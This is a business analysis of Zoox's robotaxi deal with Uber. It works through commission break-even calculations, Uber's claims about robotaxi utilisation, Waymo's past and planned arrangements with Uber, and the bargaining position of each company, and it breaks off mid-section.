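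A permit for San Francisco might not be enough for Los Angeles. Waymo already charged for rides in California, but it still had to return to both the DMV and the California Public Utilities Commission to expand. In an August 2026 letter, the California Public Utilities Commission (2026) addressed Waymo's safety plan for additional parts of Northern and Southern California, after the DMV had approved the expansion. If Zoox's pending application covers only the Bay Area, Zoox will probably have to return to both agencies too.

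### Los Angeles and the mid-2027 target

Zoox has run test vehicles in Los Angeles since spring 2025. In November 2026 it began driving its purpose-built robotaxi in Santa Monica, a coastal city next to Los Angeles (Hall, 2026, *Zoox Robotaxi Launches in Santa Monica*). Only employees and their families and friends can ride. Zoox plans to open a waitlist in 2027 and then admit early riders through Zoox Explorers, the programme it uses in San Francisco. Paid service and rides through Uber would come after that.

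Zoox may also have to win over people who live near its charging lots. The state issues the permits, but Santa Monica has spent a year fighting Waymo over two lots where the company's robotaxis recharge. Residents complained about beeping, glare and cars queuing in alleys, and some physically blocked the vehicles. In November 2025, the city council declared the lots' overnight operations a public nuisance. Waymo sued, and the city countersued. A judge barred the overnight operations in July 2026, but an appeal court put that order on hold in September.

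Zoox has started more gently. Santa Monica's city manager, Oliver Chi, praised its "measured, collaborative approach". But Zoox runs its own depots, so it could face the same complaints as its fleet grows.

Hall's report on the Santa Monica launch gives no month for paid rides and does not mention Uber. The promise of Zoox rides on Uber by mid-2027 is best treated as a target that depends on California's regulators, and it now looks optimistic.

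Waymo's history in Los Angeles shows how tight the schedule is. Waymo launched its service there in October 2023, won state approval for paid driverless rides in March 2024, and opened to everyone in its service area that November. If Zoox admitted its first public riders in January 2027 and won approval to charge five months later, as Waymo did, it could start charging in June. But Zoox has yet to charge a fare anywhere in California, and in Las Vegas its robotaxis joined Uber three months after its own paid rides began. At that pace, Uber's customers in Los Angeles would get their first Zoox rides in about September.

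## Whether extra rides from Uber are worth its commission

Uber takes a commission on every Zoox ride it sells, including rides that Zoox could have sold in its own app for the full fare. To make more money with Uber than without it, Zoox needs Uber to bring in passengers who would not otherwise have ridden with Zoox. The companies have published neither the commission nor the number of rides, so outsiders cannot calculate whether Zoox gains. They can estimate how many extra rides Zoox would need and look for signs that Uber can supply them.

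### Why a robotaxi has to stay busy

Whether a robotaxi makes money depends largely on how many paid trips it completes in a day, because most of its costs are fixed. Zoox pays for the vehicle, its depot space and the remote staff whether or not anyone rides. The main costs that rise with each trip are electricity, cleaning and wear.

Zoox does not publish its costs, but an example with invented numbers shows how the number of trips affects profit. Suppose a vehicle costs $150 a day to own and look after, the average fare is $15, and each trip adds $5 in running costs. Each trip then leaves $10 toward the daily cost, so the vehicle needs 15 trips a day to break even. At 10 trips it loses $50 a day, and at 25 it makes $100.

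Ride-hailing demand varies so much that it is hard to keep every vehicle busy. In Austin, demand on a typical Monday is about 45% of Saturday's, and the quietest times of day bring about 5% as many requests as the busiest times of the week, according to Uber's *Q4 2025 Prepared Remarks* (2026). Human drivers can go home when there are few requests, and Uber doesn't pay for their cars. A robotaxi company with enough vehicles for Saturday needs fewer than half of them on Monday.

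Khosrowshahi has used this argument for years to try to win over robotaxi companies. In August 2024 he told investors that these companies would need to keep their expensive vehicles in use as close to 24 hours a day as possible, according to MarketBeat (2024). Uber proposes that human drivers cover peak demand while a smaller robotaxi fleet works steadily. Uber's *Unlocking the Promise of Autonomy* (2026) warns that without human drivers, companies will end up with "larger, underutilized fleets". Uber has an interest in making this argument, but idle vehicles are expensive.

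Uber also has far more customers than Zoox, with 202 million people using its apps each month at the end of 2025. But they help Zoox only if enough of them would not have booked in the Zoox app and their rides earn more than Uber takes in commission.

### The break-even

An additional ride is one Zoox would not have sold without Uber. A diverted ride is one a customer books through Uber but would otherwise have booked in the Zoox app.

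Let *f* be the fare, *c* the share Uber keeps and *v* the running cost of a trip. On an additional ride, Zoox receives *f*(1 − *c*) and spends *v*. On a diverted ride it would have spent *v* anyway, so it simply loses the commission, *cf*. Uber therefore pays off when:

additional rides × (*f*(1 − *c*) − *v*) > diverted rides × *cf*

With an illustrative fare of $15, a commission of 20% and a running cost of $5, Zoox gains $7 on each additional ride and loses $3 on each ride diverted from its own app. It needs about 43 additional rides to recover the $300 it loses on every 100 diverted ones, so at least 30% of the rides Uber sells have to be additional for Zoox to break even.

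That target is not demanding, but it is sensitive to the assumptions. Gridwise's *Inside the Q2 2026 rideshare economy* provides a rough check on them, putting Uber's median price at $18.01 and its average platform fee at $5.30 a trip.

| Illustrative case | Fare | Commission | Running cost | Gain per additional ride | Additional rides needed per 100 diverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $15.00 | $3.00 | $5.00 | $7.00 | 43 |
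| 30% commission | $15.00 | $4.50 | $5.00 | $5.50 | 82 |
| Higher running cost | $15.00 | $3.00 | $8.00 | $4.00 | 75 |
| Gridwise's price and fee | $18.01 | $5.30 | $5.00 | $7.71 | 69 |

The Gridwise figures suggest that 20% may be low, since $5.30 is about 29% of $18.01. But they are a loose guide, because they mix a median with an average and describe a market where almost all drivers are human. Zoox supplies its own vehicle and is owned by Amazon, so it may have got better terms.

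The calculation also leaves out the vehicle's fixed cost of $150 a day, because Zoox pays that whether or not an idle vehicle takes an Uber ride. This is reasonable for vehicles Zoox already has. But if Zoox built more vehicles just to serve Uber's customers, each trip would contribute $7 toward the vehicle's fixed costs rather than $10, and the vehicle would need 22 trips a day to cover them instead of 15.

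### What a Zoox costs in each app

So far the fare has been the same in both apps, which is probably a mistake. Zoox set its fares at about the level of the "comfort" tier on other ride-hailing apps, which typically costs 20% to 40% more than a standard ride, according to ARY News' *Zoox to start paid robotaxi rides in Las Vegas* (2026). Riders pay a base fare plus an amount for time and distance along the best route. Zoox shows any airport fee upfront and does not charge more if the vehicle takes a longer route. TMTPost's *亚马逊旗下Zoox将在美国拉斯维加斯启动付费自动驾驶出行服务* reported that Zoox declined to give further details of its fares.

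The premium for a comfort ride varies a lot. Carscoops' *Zoox Robotaxi Skips The Human Driver* (2026) compared prices for one trip in Detroit and found UberX at about $52 and Uber's Comfort at $81, over 50% more. On Lyft, the gap for the same trip was only about 10%. These Detroit prices are weak evidence for Las Vegas, where early riders found Zoox only slightly more expensive than standard ride-hailing.

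Uber can send a Zoox to someone who has booked a standard UberX or the cheaper Wait & Save. If Zoox receives a share of what that rider pays, a ride diverted from its own app costs it more than the commission. Suppose the UberX fare is $15 and Zoox would have charged $18 for the same trip. After a 20% commission, Zoox receives $12, so it loses $6, not just the $3 commission, and needs 86 additional rides to make up for every 100 diverted. If Zoox would have charged $21, it needs 129.

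These numbers would change if Uber paid Zoox a fixed amount per trip, or if a high proportion of bookings were for Comfort. But the price gap between the two apps could matter to Zoox as much as the commission does.

### If the fleet is already full

The deal looks worst for a small fleet that its own customers already keep busy. If every Zoox has a passenger or is on its way to one, each Uber ride takes a vehicle from someone waiting in the Zoox app, and the total number of rides doesn't rise. Even if the Uber passenger has never heard of Zoox, the company loses the same income as on a diverted ride, because it gives up a full fare for a fare minus commission. It also annoys one of its own customers.

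Zoox seemed close to this position in the autumn of 2026. Herger had trouble finding a free vehicle in September, weeks after Zoox began charging, and another rider waited 35 minutes at the airport. Zoox had only 105 vehicles in July, so it couldn't simply send more. But there seem to be no published figures for its average waiting time, and two riders are a small sample.

Zoox's passenger numbers, by contrast, give the impression that its fleet was not busy around the clock. In the six months before the Uber announcement, it carried roughly 1,600 people a day across Las Vegas and San Francisco with perhaps 50 to 100 vehicles. That is 16 to 32 people per vehicle each day, or 8 to 16 trips if the average ride carried two people. This estimate is very rough, since some vehicles were probably testing rather than carrying the public, and the service covered only a few places. Both impressions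 can be right if Zoox runs out of vehicles in the evening and has plenty at breakfast.

Even with its whole fleet busy, Zoox could sometimes earn more by taking Uber rides, because Uber raises its prices when requests outnumber drivers. With a 20% commission, Zoox would earn more from an Uber ride than from an $18 ride in its own app once Uber's fare passed $22.50. That assumes Zoox's own price doesn't change and Uber passes on a share of the increase. Otherwise Zoox would want to keep its vehicles for its own customers on a busy night, and the companies have not said whether it can do that.

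### Where additional rides could come from

Quiet hours are the most promising source of worthwhile extra rides. A Zoox parked outside a casino at six in the morning earns nothing, so even a cheap Wait & Save trip is worth taking if it covers the running cost. Uber also gets fewer requests then, but its business is so much larger than Zoox's that a small fraction of those requests could keep a few dozen vehicles occupied.

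Pooling requests from two apps also evens out some of the randomness in demand. Suppose one neighbourhood produces an average of four Zoox requests an hour, arriving at random. The number typically varies by about two either way, or half the average. With an average of sixteen requests an hour from both apps combined, it varies by about four, or a quarter of the average. Zoox can then place its vehicles with more confidence that someone will need them. But pooling smooths out only chance variation, not a drop in demand across both apps, such as on a quiet Monday morning in Las Vegas.

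Many human drivers keep Uber and Lyft open at once for much the same reason, and take whichever good trip comes first. They pay a commission on both apps, but Zoox pays one only on Uber rides, so it should prefer the request in its own app when two similar ones arrive together.

Visitors are another likely source of extra rides. Uber said in February that about 40% of its American riders take trips outside their home city. Many people arriving in Las Vegas already have its app and a saved payment card, so they don't need to install another app for a two-night stay. Zoox also has a chance to win these visitors directly at the airport, where a free-looking vehicle at the kerb is decent advertising.

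Uber's way of choosing vehicles probably limits diversion, because anyone determined to ride in a Zoox has good reason to stay with the Zoox app. A passenger who requests an UberX and gets a Zoox would most likely have ridden with a human driver otherwise. People who compare both apps are more of a problem, because they may choose Uber for being cheaper or quicker and still end up in a Zoox.

This could change when Uber adds its planned option for requesting a self-driving car. Uber expects the option to make its partners' vehicles busier, which is plausible for a company that has no app of its own. But it would also make Uber a better substitute for the Zoox app, and so divert more rides from it.

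Zoox also has to compete with Motional for Uber's requests, and each trip that Uber gives to Motional is one fewer for Zoox.

### Shorter empty drives and a cheap experiment

A vehicle that drops someone off downtown may have to drive back to the Strip empty to find its next passenger. If it also takes Uber requests, it is more likely to find one nearby. This saves running costs and time, and the time matters most when the whole fleet is busy.

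Suppose an average trip takes 15 minutes with a passenger and 10 minutes of empty driving and waiting, so a vehicle can complete 2.4 trips an hour. If requests from Uber cut the 10 minutes to 7, it can complete about 2.7, or 14% more. Some Uber rides would then add to Zoox's total, even though the fleet had seemed to have no room for them. The gain would be smaller if Zoox's vehicles already found passengers near most of their stops, or if the two companies' dispatch systems worked badly together.

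Zoox may also accept a loss for now because it needs to learn how Uber's passengers cope with a driverless car, where they want to go, and how to handle bookings from two apps without sending the same vehicle to two people at once. Zoox is better off making mistakes with 100 vehicles than with 2,000.

The experiment is also cheap. If 100 vehicles each gave ten Uber rides a day, and riders would otherwise have booked all of them on Zoox's app, a $3 commission per ride would cost Zoox $3,000 a day, or about $1.1 million a year. Even two or three times that would be a tiny expense for Amazon. The companies have not said that Zoox made the deal to learn, but that would explain why it joined Uber before it had many vehicles to spare.

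### Uber's figures on busier robotaxis

Uber says that robotaxis on its platform complete about 30% more trips a day. Invezz's *Amazon Zoox taps Uber platform to accelerate robotaxi rollout* repeated the figure when Zoox and Uber announced their agreement, and described it as a comparison with "independent platforms". If being on Uber raised a Zoox's daily trips by that much, the commission would be easy to justify. With the illustrative numbers, a vehicle that made 20 trips a day from its own app would gain six rides worth $42, enough to make up for 14 diverted ones.

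But Uber did not measure that. In its February remarks, it estimated average trips per vehicle in Austin and Atlanta, where Waymo's cars take bookings through Uber, and compared them with averages in "other major AV markets" (cities with autonomous vehicles). In Uber's *Q4 2025 Earnings Call* (2026), Khosrowshahi described the same 30% as an advantage over standalone platforms, based on "publicly available data". Uber was therefore comparing different cities, and it estimated the other companies' figures from outside.

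The number of trips a robotaxi makes per day differs between cities by much more than 30%, even when the same kind of app serves them. Uber estimated that a robotaxi in Los Angeles makes about half as many trips a day as one in San Francisco. Robotaxi companies used their own apps in both cities. Their rides in Los Angeles were about 20% cheaper than UberX, while those in San Francisco cost at least 15% more than an equivalent trip. Neither the type of app nor the price explains why robotaxis were less busy in Los Angeles.

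Uber also said that its cars in Austin and Atlanta made more than twice as many trips as those in Los Angeles. San Francisco's cars made about twice as many as Los Angeles's, so Uber's two cities appear roughly level with San Francisco or a little ahead. A company's own app can evidently keep its robotaxis very busy in the right city. Much of the 30% advantage may come from including Los Angeles in the average.

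This should make Zoox more interested in Uber for Los Angeles than for Las Vegas. If robotaxis with their own apps do stand idle more often in Los Angeles, Zoox will have more empty time there for Uber to fill.

Earlier, in spring 2025, Khosrowshahi said that about 100 Waymo cars in Austin were busier than over 99% of the city's Uber drivers, measured by completed trips per day, according to techyes' *Uber says Waymo is outperforming its human drivers in Austin*. One would expect this, because a robotaxi is online for most of the day and most Uber drivers work part-time. Uber reports that 61% of its drivers and couriers worldwide use the app for less than 20 hours a week. A useful comparison would count trips per hour online, or compare these cars with Waymo cars in the same city that use Waymo's own app.

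The fleets behind these claims were small. Molla reported in *Uber says it's doing better in markets where it has autonomous vehicles* that Waymo had just over 100 vehicles in Austin and "dozens" in Atlanta in September 2025. By February, Uber put the two cities' total in the hundreds and said that trips per vehicle had held steady as it added more. That is somewhat reassuring, but Szumski (2026) reported in *Uber Earnings* that Uber expected to have only 700 autonomous vehicles on its whole platform by the end of 2026. Uber gets enough requests to easily find suitable trips for so few cars, but it may struggle to do so for thousands.

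In August 2026, Khosrowshahi said on Uber's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that vehicles on Uber "often" made between the mid-20s and low 30s of trips a day. That would be more than the 22 trips that a vehicle serving only Uber's customers needs in the illustration. However, "often" is not an average, and he did not say which cities or how many vehicles he meant.

Uber's claim about waiting times has a similar weakness. The company estimated that people in Austin and Atlanta waited about 25% less for a robotaxi than people in other major robotaxi cities. But when no robotaxi is close, Uber can give the trip to a human driver, which Zoox's own app can't do. Handing off those trips removes many of the longest waits from Uber's robotaxi average.

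Uber's growth is also weak evidence that Zoox benefits. According to Molla, Khosrowshahi said Uber's growth in Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta was more than twice that in the rest of the United States, but Uber could grow quickly in those cities while its robotaxi partners gained little. In Uber's *Q2 2026 Prepared Remarks* (2026), he predicted that some developers would keep their own apps and join Uber to "access incremental demand, and improve fleet utilization". Zoox's arrangement fits that description, but he gave no figures for a company that had done this. Waymo's cars in Austin and Atlanta are a poor substitute because they depend on Uber for bookings, so Uber can't draw rides away from Waymo's own app there.

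Zoox can measure Uber's effect on its trips and income much better than Uber's published figures do. It could make some of its Las Vegas vehicles available to Uber on randomly chosen days, keep them only in its own app on the other days, and compare total trips and income across the fleet. It would have to count the whole fleet because a vehicle could look busier on Uber days just by taking customers from other Zoox vehicles.

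## Who keeps the rider, and what Waymo's experience with Uber shows

Selling rides through Uber affects Zoox's relationship with riders as well as its trips and income. Someone who books a Zoox through Uber remains Uber's customer, and if a robotaxi company sells most of its rides this way, hardly anyone may look for it elsewhere. Waymo, which has sold rides through Uber since 2023, has faced the same problem and now plans to open its own app in the two cities where Uber is the only way to book a Waymo.

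### What it means to keep the rider

A ride-hailing company holds a rider's account and payment card, keeps a record of their trips, collects their ratings and sets the price. The most important part of its relationship with the rider is that they open its app the next time they need a car.

Waymo has all of this for people who book in its own app, and uses it. In September 2026, it announced discounts for riders in the San Francisco Bay Area who also use public transport. *Advocates Skeptical About Waymo's 'Transit Rewards' Program* (Rudick, 2026) reported that riders have to link a Visa card in the Waymo app to take part. At the end of 2025, Waymo also sorted its riders into types such as Night Owl and Commuter based on their trips (Waymo, *2025 year in review*, 2025). The types were meant to be fun, but Waymo could use the same records to decide whom to offer a cheap ride on a slow day.

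Waymo gets much less of this when the ride comes through Uber. When the service launched in Atlanta, RTTNews reported that passengers could unlock the doors, start the trip and contact support from the Uber app. Uber also has the ratings, which averaged 4.9 stars in Austin at the time. Waymo presumably still has the data its cars record, such as the route, but it can't send discounts to riders whose accounts it doesn't hold.

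The price also depends on who sells the ride. Passengers on Uber pay the same for a Waymo as for a human driver, according to Uber's *Riders in Austin and Atlanta can now access Waymo autonomous rides* (2026). Waymo can charge more in its own app. The Rideshare Guy reported that Waymo's average Bay Area trip cost $19.69, compared with $17.47 for Uber and $15.47 for Lyft, in January 2026 data from the price-comparison company Obi.

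### The argument against platforms

The argument against selling rides through a platform is that the platform holds the rider's account and everything that comes with it, so riders become loyal to the platform, which can then replace one robotaxi company with another. Uber hopes for something close to this. It is betting that driverless technology will one day become a commodity, and it has signed agreements with more than a dozen developers, according to TTNews' *Uber, Waymo end Phoenix robotaxi pilot on Uber app*.

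Uber holds the account, but a passenger can also open one with the robotaxi company. The company also has the passenger in its vehicle for perhaps a quarter of an hour, which is more attention than most suppliers get. A Zoox should be more memorable than a Hyundai fitted with roof sensors.

Loyalty to Uber may be mostly habit, since installing a second app takes a couple of minutes and many people already compare Uber with Lyft. But habit matters a lot when the alternatives are similar, and someone late for dinner will probably open whichever app worked last time.

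To replace a robotaxi company, Uber needs another one that works as well in the same city, and there have been few to choose from. In 2024 it agreed to offer rides from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, but Fortune (2025) reported that General Motors closed the service before the partners had named a city. Robotaxi companies will become easier to replace as more of them get their vehicles and permits ready, so they can't rely on this scarcity for long.

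### Phoenix, where both apps sold Waymos

Waymo and Uber were unlikely partners. They had settled a legal dispute for $245 million, and Uber later sold its self-driving division after a 2018 crash in Arizona killed a pedestrian, according to Fortune (2025). Uber then turned to partnerships.

Waymo had been charging for rides in its own app in Phoenix since 2020. In May 2023, it announced that it would put a set number of its cars there on Uber for rides and local deliveries (Waymo, 2023). Rides began in October. Uber customers who requested one of four ride types could be matched with a Waymo and choose whether to accept it (Waymo, 2023). People in Phoenix could still use Waymo's own app.

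*Waymo and Uber quietly part ways in Phoenix after three years* (Popa, 2026) noted that Phoenix was the only city where Waymo sold rides both in its own app and through Uber. That makes it the closest precedent for Zoox in Las Vegas, but the deployment was tiny, and Uber said it had reached "just over a dozen vehicles dedicated to the program". If those cars served only Uber's customers, Phoenix did not test whether one fleet can usefully take requests from two apps.

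Lack of demand does not seem to have been the problem. Waymo said the partnership completed hundreds of thousands of trips. Even 200,000 trips over roughly 31 months would average about 210 a day, or 16 for each of 13 cars, although Waymo's total may include food deliveries.

The deliveries ended in May 2025 and the rides in May 2026. The companies did not announce the end of the rides and confirmed it only on 29 June, after riders noticed that the cars had disappeared from Uber, so some accounts date the split to June. Uber said the contract had reached its end date, Quartz (2026) reported. That explains the timing, but not why the contract wasn't renewed.

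Waymo and Uber seem not to have needed each other in Phoenix. Waymo called the pilot productive and returned the cars to its own fleet there, which also carries deliveries for DoorDash, an Uber competitor. Uber was already preparing to work with another robotaxi company in the city, according to Reuters' *Uber, Waymo end robotaxi partnership in Phoenix* (2026).

### Austin and Atlanta, where only Uber did

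Waymo's service opened in Austin in March 2025 and in Atlanta that June, and in both cities people could book it only through Uber. Vimal (2026) reported in *Waymo weighs ending Uber robotaxi partnership* that Uber also oversees the fleets with a partner called Avomo.

The exclusivity appears to bind Uber as well. Uber's spokesperson said that ending the exclusivity would "allow us to launch with other AV providers in those cities".

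Waymo and Uber have not extended the arrangement to any other city. Since the Atlanta launch, Waymo has opened in six more cities outside San Francisco and Los Angeles using its own app, according to TTNews' *Waymo explores options to leave Uber robotaxi deal*.

The partners also disagreed about how to run the service. Vimal relayed a Financial Times report, based on unnamed sources, that Waymo had complained about dirty cars and poor routing. In May 2026, dozens of Waymos blocked a cul-de-sac in Atlanta, and the sources blamed Uber for sending them there. Uber complained that Waymo's deployment was limited and that its cars became unavailable in bad weather. It also objected to the financial terms and contacted Waymo after cars in Austin drove past stopped school buses.

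Some of this friction comes from splitting one service between two companies. A passenger who finds rubbish on the seat of a Waymo will probably blame Waymo, even if cleaning the car was someone else's job. Zoox has avoided that problem in Las Vegas by looking after its own vehicles.

### The end of exclusivity is not the end of the partnership

By July 2026, Waymo had told Uber that it would end their exclusive arrangement in Austin and Atlanta by launching its own app there in January 2028, the earliest date the contract allows. Uber said the app would run "alongside their existing deployment with Uber".

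Several reports have confused this with a complete split. The headline of Ubergizmo's *Waymo To End Uber Partnership And Launch Standalone App In 2028* (2026) announces the end of the partnership, but the article describes the end of an exclusive one. Huang (2026), in *Waymo weighs ending Uber robotaxi role as app control battle intensifies*, put the end of Uber's exclusive role in May 2028, which is when the contract expires. The two dates mark different changes:

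- **January 2028:** Waymo can sell rides in its own app, and Uber can add other robotaxi companies. Uber continues to sell Waymos.
- **May 2028:** The current contract ends. The companies can renew it, replace it or part ways.

Uber said the current fleet would stay on its app through at least May 2028. That leaves open what happens to any cars Waymo adds after January, which could presumably go straight to Waymo's own app.

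Popa (2026) reported in *Waymo to end Uber exclusivity in Austin and Atlanta* that Uber's shares fell more than 4% on the news and closed below $66. This looks like a strong reaction to a change that was eighteen months away and affected only two cities, so investors were probably thinking about the rest of the country, where Waymo's growth could take business from Uber.

### Why Waymo wants its own app there

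Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, explained the decision in a Bloomberg interview in November 2026. Waymo had originally gone to Uber to reach a broad range of riders, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Plans Direct App Bookings in Austin, Atlanta Starting January 2028* (2026). But people who book through Uber may get a Waymo or a human driver, which Mawakana called "a little bit of a crapshoot". She added that Waymo valued a direct relationship with its riders and had heard feedback from customers in Austin and Atlanta.

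Uber plans to keep listing Waymos while the agreement lasts, and says it is prepared to bring in other robotaxi companies once it can. In July it defended networks that combine robotaxis with human drivers, saying they "get the technology to consumers sooner" and give policymakers a practical way to manage the change.

Mawakana's complaint is fair, but Uber is only partly responsible for the uncertainty over whether a rider gets a Waymo. Riders can improve their chances by changing a setting, and they can turn down a Waymo, but they can't insist on one. Their chances also depend on how many cars Waymo supplies, and Uber thought Waymo supplied too few.

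Uber plans to add an option to request a self-driving car, which could also remove much of the uncertainty. In Austin and Atlanta, it would work almost like a Waymo button as long as Uber offers no other robotaxis there. But Waymo still wouldn't have the riders' accounts, so the direct relationship with riders is probably a more important reason for Mawakana than the uncertainty she called a "crapshoot."

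### What Waymo has achieved with its own app

Waymo has won a sizeable share of several markets without much help from Uber. Its share of ride-hailing spending in San Francisco rose from around 1% two years after its 2021 launch to over 14% by early January 2025, according to Earnest Analytics' *Waymo is officially taking share from Uber in 2025*. Uber's share fell from 63% at the end of 2023 to less than 55%.

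More recent estimates from the research firm YipitData put Waymo's share of ride-hailing bookings in June 2026 at 15% in San Francisco and Los Angeles and 16% in Phoenix (Darth Sahara, 2026, *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США*). The shares had reached 16% in San Francisco, 17% in Los Angeles and 19% in Phoenix in recent months.

An older estimate for San Francisco is much higher. The Star's *Waymo leads autonomous taxi race in the US* (2025) put Waymo's share at 27% as of April 2025, ahead of Lyft. A chart published by the investment firm BOND shows that this estimate covered only Waymo's operating zone in the city, which has since expanded. Because the two figures cover different areas, the gap between them doesn't show that Waymo lost nearly half its share. Waymo could have a smaller share of a larger area and still carry more people.

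Waymo's customers also seem to come back. Earnest Analytics found that over 33% of them were still using it 13 quarters after their first trip, compared with 23% for Uber and 14% for Lyft. But anyone with that much history in early 2025 must have started by about the end of 2021, when few people had access to a robotaxi, and was probably more enthusiastic than the average person is now.

It is harder to tell whether Waymo's riders left Uber. Earnest Analytics found that Uber users spent an average of $189 on Uber in the quarter before their first Waymo ride and $174 four quarters after it. The drop suggests some switching to Waymo, but Earnest did not compare these users with similar people who had never tried Waymo.

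A later study made that comparison using receipts from established Uber riders in Los Angeles, the Bay Area and Phoenix. YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) looked at 268 people who first used Waymo's own app in the second half of 2025. Their Uber trips fell by 13.8% between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, close to the 13.2% fall among 9,493 riders who never used Waymo. The Waymo users' total trips across all three apps rose by 11%, so they seem to have added Waymo rather than given up Uber for it.

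The sample is small, and the Waymo users were taking 72% more Uber trips than the others to begin with. They also chose to try Waymo, so the comparison can't establish what Waymo caused. Still, it counts against the idea that one company has to have the rider to itself, because these people already used Uber when they installed Waymo's app and kept using Uber afterward.

A company that keeps riders on its own app can still drive many miles without them. Waymo uses only its own app in California, and 47.9% of the miles it drove there in the third quarter of 2026 had no rider aboard, up from 41.1% in the second. Hubbard (2026) suggested in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that the fleet might have grown faster than demand, that Waymo might have been using cars to prepare for new areas, or that it might still have been recovering from a pause in freeway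 driving.

Nearly half of Waymo's miles in its most established state are empty, so even Waymo might have some use for another source of requests. Some empty driving is unavoidable, though, and there is no comparable figure for Austin or Atlanta showing whether Uber fills the cars better.

### What carries over to Zoox

Zoox's arrangement in Las Vegas looks more like Waymo's in Phoenix than the one in Austin and Atlanta.

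| | Waymo in Phoenix | Waymo in Austin and Atlanta | Zoox in Las Vegas |
|---|---|---|---|
| On Uber from | October 2023 | March 2025 and June 2025 | November 2026 |
| Company's own app | Open throughout | Planned for January 2028 | Open throughout |
| Vehicles on Uber | Just over a dozen | Hundreds | Undisclosed |
| Uber contract ends | Ended May 2026 | May 2028 | Undisclosed |

Uber customers in Las Vegas can't specifically request a Zoox, just as those in Austin can't specifically request a Waymo. But a Las Vegas customer who gets a Zoox and enjoys it can install the Zoox app that evening and book another, while an Austin customer who enjoys a Waymo has to go back to Uber and may not get one.

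Uber could therefore serve as unusually good advertising for Zoox's own app, because Zoox could earn money from the introductory ride. How well this works depends on how many riders switch, and the companies have published no figures. They also haven't said whether Zoox may promote its app to Uber's passengers inside the vehicle, which Uber would have good reason to forbid.

Zoox will find it hard to turn first-time riders into regulars in Las Vegas because so many people there are visitors. Most of them have no use for the Zoox app at home, where they can still use Uber. Zoox therefore probably loses little by leaving a weekend visitor's account with Uber. Keeping riders on its own app will matter more in Los Angeles, where a commuter who might take a hundred rides a year is worth much more to Zoox and can already use Waymo's app.

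Waymo's market share is a poor guide to what Zoox can achieve alone, because Waymo built its following over years and with a far larger fleet. People soon stop opening an app that repeatedly shows no cars available. Zoox can build a relationship with riders through its own app, but it also needs enough vehicles to keep them using it.

### Temporary help or a lasting second channel

Waymo's experience fits two accounts of what Uber is for. In the first, a robotaxi company uses Uber to reach riders only until enough people know its own app. That matches Mawakana's explanation of why Waymo went to Uber. It also fits later events, since the companies let their Phoenix contract expire and Waymo has since entered some cities without Uber. If Zoox follows this path, it will put most of its new vehicles into its own app and eventually let the Uber agreement lapse.

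Uber could instead remain a second channel permanently. Regular customers would use the robotaxi company's app, while Uber would bring in visitors, occasional riders and trips at quiet times. Waymo's plans for 2028 fit this better than some headlines suggest. Vimal reported that Waymo intends at first to sell rides through both its own app and Uber's in Austin and Atlanta, much as it does with Lyft in Nashville, though it has not ruled out a full separation. The receipts study also supports this, because people who started using Waymo's app kept using Uber too.

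Waymo has made it fairly clear that it does not want Uber to be its only seller in a city. Zoox never agreed to exclusivity, so Waymo's objection hardly applies to it. Zoox needs to know whether a company with its own popular app still finds Uber worth the commission. The Phoenix pilot was too small to show this. Waymo will face that decision on a much larger scale in May 2028, after four months of selling rides in both apps in Austin and Atlanta.

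## Bargaining power between Zoox and Uber

Bargaining power depends on what each side would lose without a deal. A company can hold out for better terms if it would lose little, but it has to accept what the other side offers if it has no other way to sell its rides.

Suppose, as in the commission example, that the fare is $15, the trip costs Zoox $5 to run, and Uber would keep $3 if a human driver took it. If the Zoox vehicle would otherwise be empty, Zoox makes money on the trip at any commission below $10. Uber wants at least the $3 it could get from the human driver. Any commission between $3 and $10 therefore leaves both companies better off, and they bargain over where in that range it falls. But if one of Zoox's own customers is waiting to pay $15 for the same vehicle, any commission leaves Zoox worse off.

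The real commission is secret, so outsiders can't see who bargained better. They can see a good deal about each company's alternatives.

### Why Uber needs other companies' robotaxis

Singh recounts that Uber once believed it had to develop its own self-driving car to survive. The fear was reasonable because a company that no longer needed drivers could undercut Uber and refuse to share the technology. After selling its self-driving division, Uber turned to selling rides in other companies' vehicles. It now needs several other companies to develop working self-driving cars, but it no longer has to build the best one itself.

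Khosrowshahi expects several companies to develop capable self-driving systems. On Uber's August earnings call, he compared these systems to AI models, where many people had expected one winner but several emerged. But he acknowledged on the same call that companies have to deploy robotaxis city by city, so Uber could have a dozen capable suppliers around the world and still only one in Atlanta.

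Uber had more than 30 self-driving partners by November, according to Technopolis News, but that figure includes makers of delivery robots and drones, and some partners had not started commercial service. Uber's partners in March included Waymo, Pony.ai, WeRide and May Mobility. Tesla had turned Uber down and was the only prominent robotaxi company missing, according to *Uber ups robotaxi bet with steering-wheel free Zoox rides in Las Vegas* (Oreskovic, 2026). In August, Uber had self-driving vehicles in seven cities and expected to reach 15 by the end of the year.

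Losing Waymo would hurt Uber more than losing any other supplier, and Waymo plans to open its own app in Austin and Atlanta in January 2028. If Waymo then puts its new cars on that app, Uber will need other robotaxis to keep growing in those cities. Having other suppliers would also help Uber negotiate with Waymo. Khosrowshahi called Waymo "a very, very important partner" but said Uber did not want to depend on one company. He added that Uber had time to develop its other partnerships and create "a competitive playing field with attractive commercials", meaning that he would like suppliers to compete on price.

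Uber can probably wait a few years. Khosrowshahi put robotaxi trips at hundreds of thousands a week, compared with about 300 million trips on Uber, including deliveries. The 20 largest American cities, where robotaxis are spreading first, account for only 30% of Uber's US bookings.

He also said that Uber's trip growth in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix sped up in the second quarter, even though Waymo competes there. But Uber's finance chief, Balaji Krishnamurthy, said on the same call that Uber was reinvesting its insurance savings in the market, particularly in California. Uber may have grown faster because it spent more, even while losing some customers to Waymo.

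### Uber's vehicle programmes with partners

Uber is also investing to create more suppliers. Krishnamurthy described investing about $10 billion in self-driving vehicles over several years. Some of the money buys shares in software developers, which puts Uber among the first to get their technology when it is ready. The rest supports depots, property and car makers that want firm orders before they build. Uber has commitments for about 120,000 vehicles over the next few years.

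Uber is equipping hundreds of cars with sensors to record the situations that ride-hailing vehicles encounter. It plans to give the data to all its partners so that they do not each have to collect their own. Khosrowshahi presented this as a way to speed up the whole industry. It would also help weaker developers catch up, which would give Uber more alternatives to Waymo and Zoox.

Three of the programmes are aimed at American cities:

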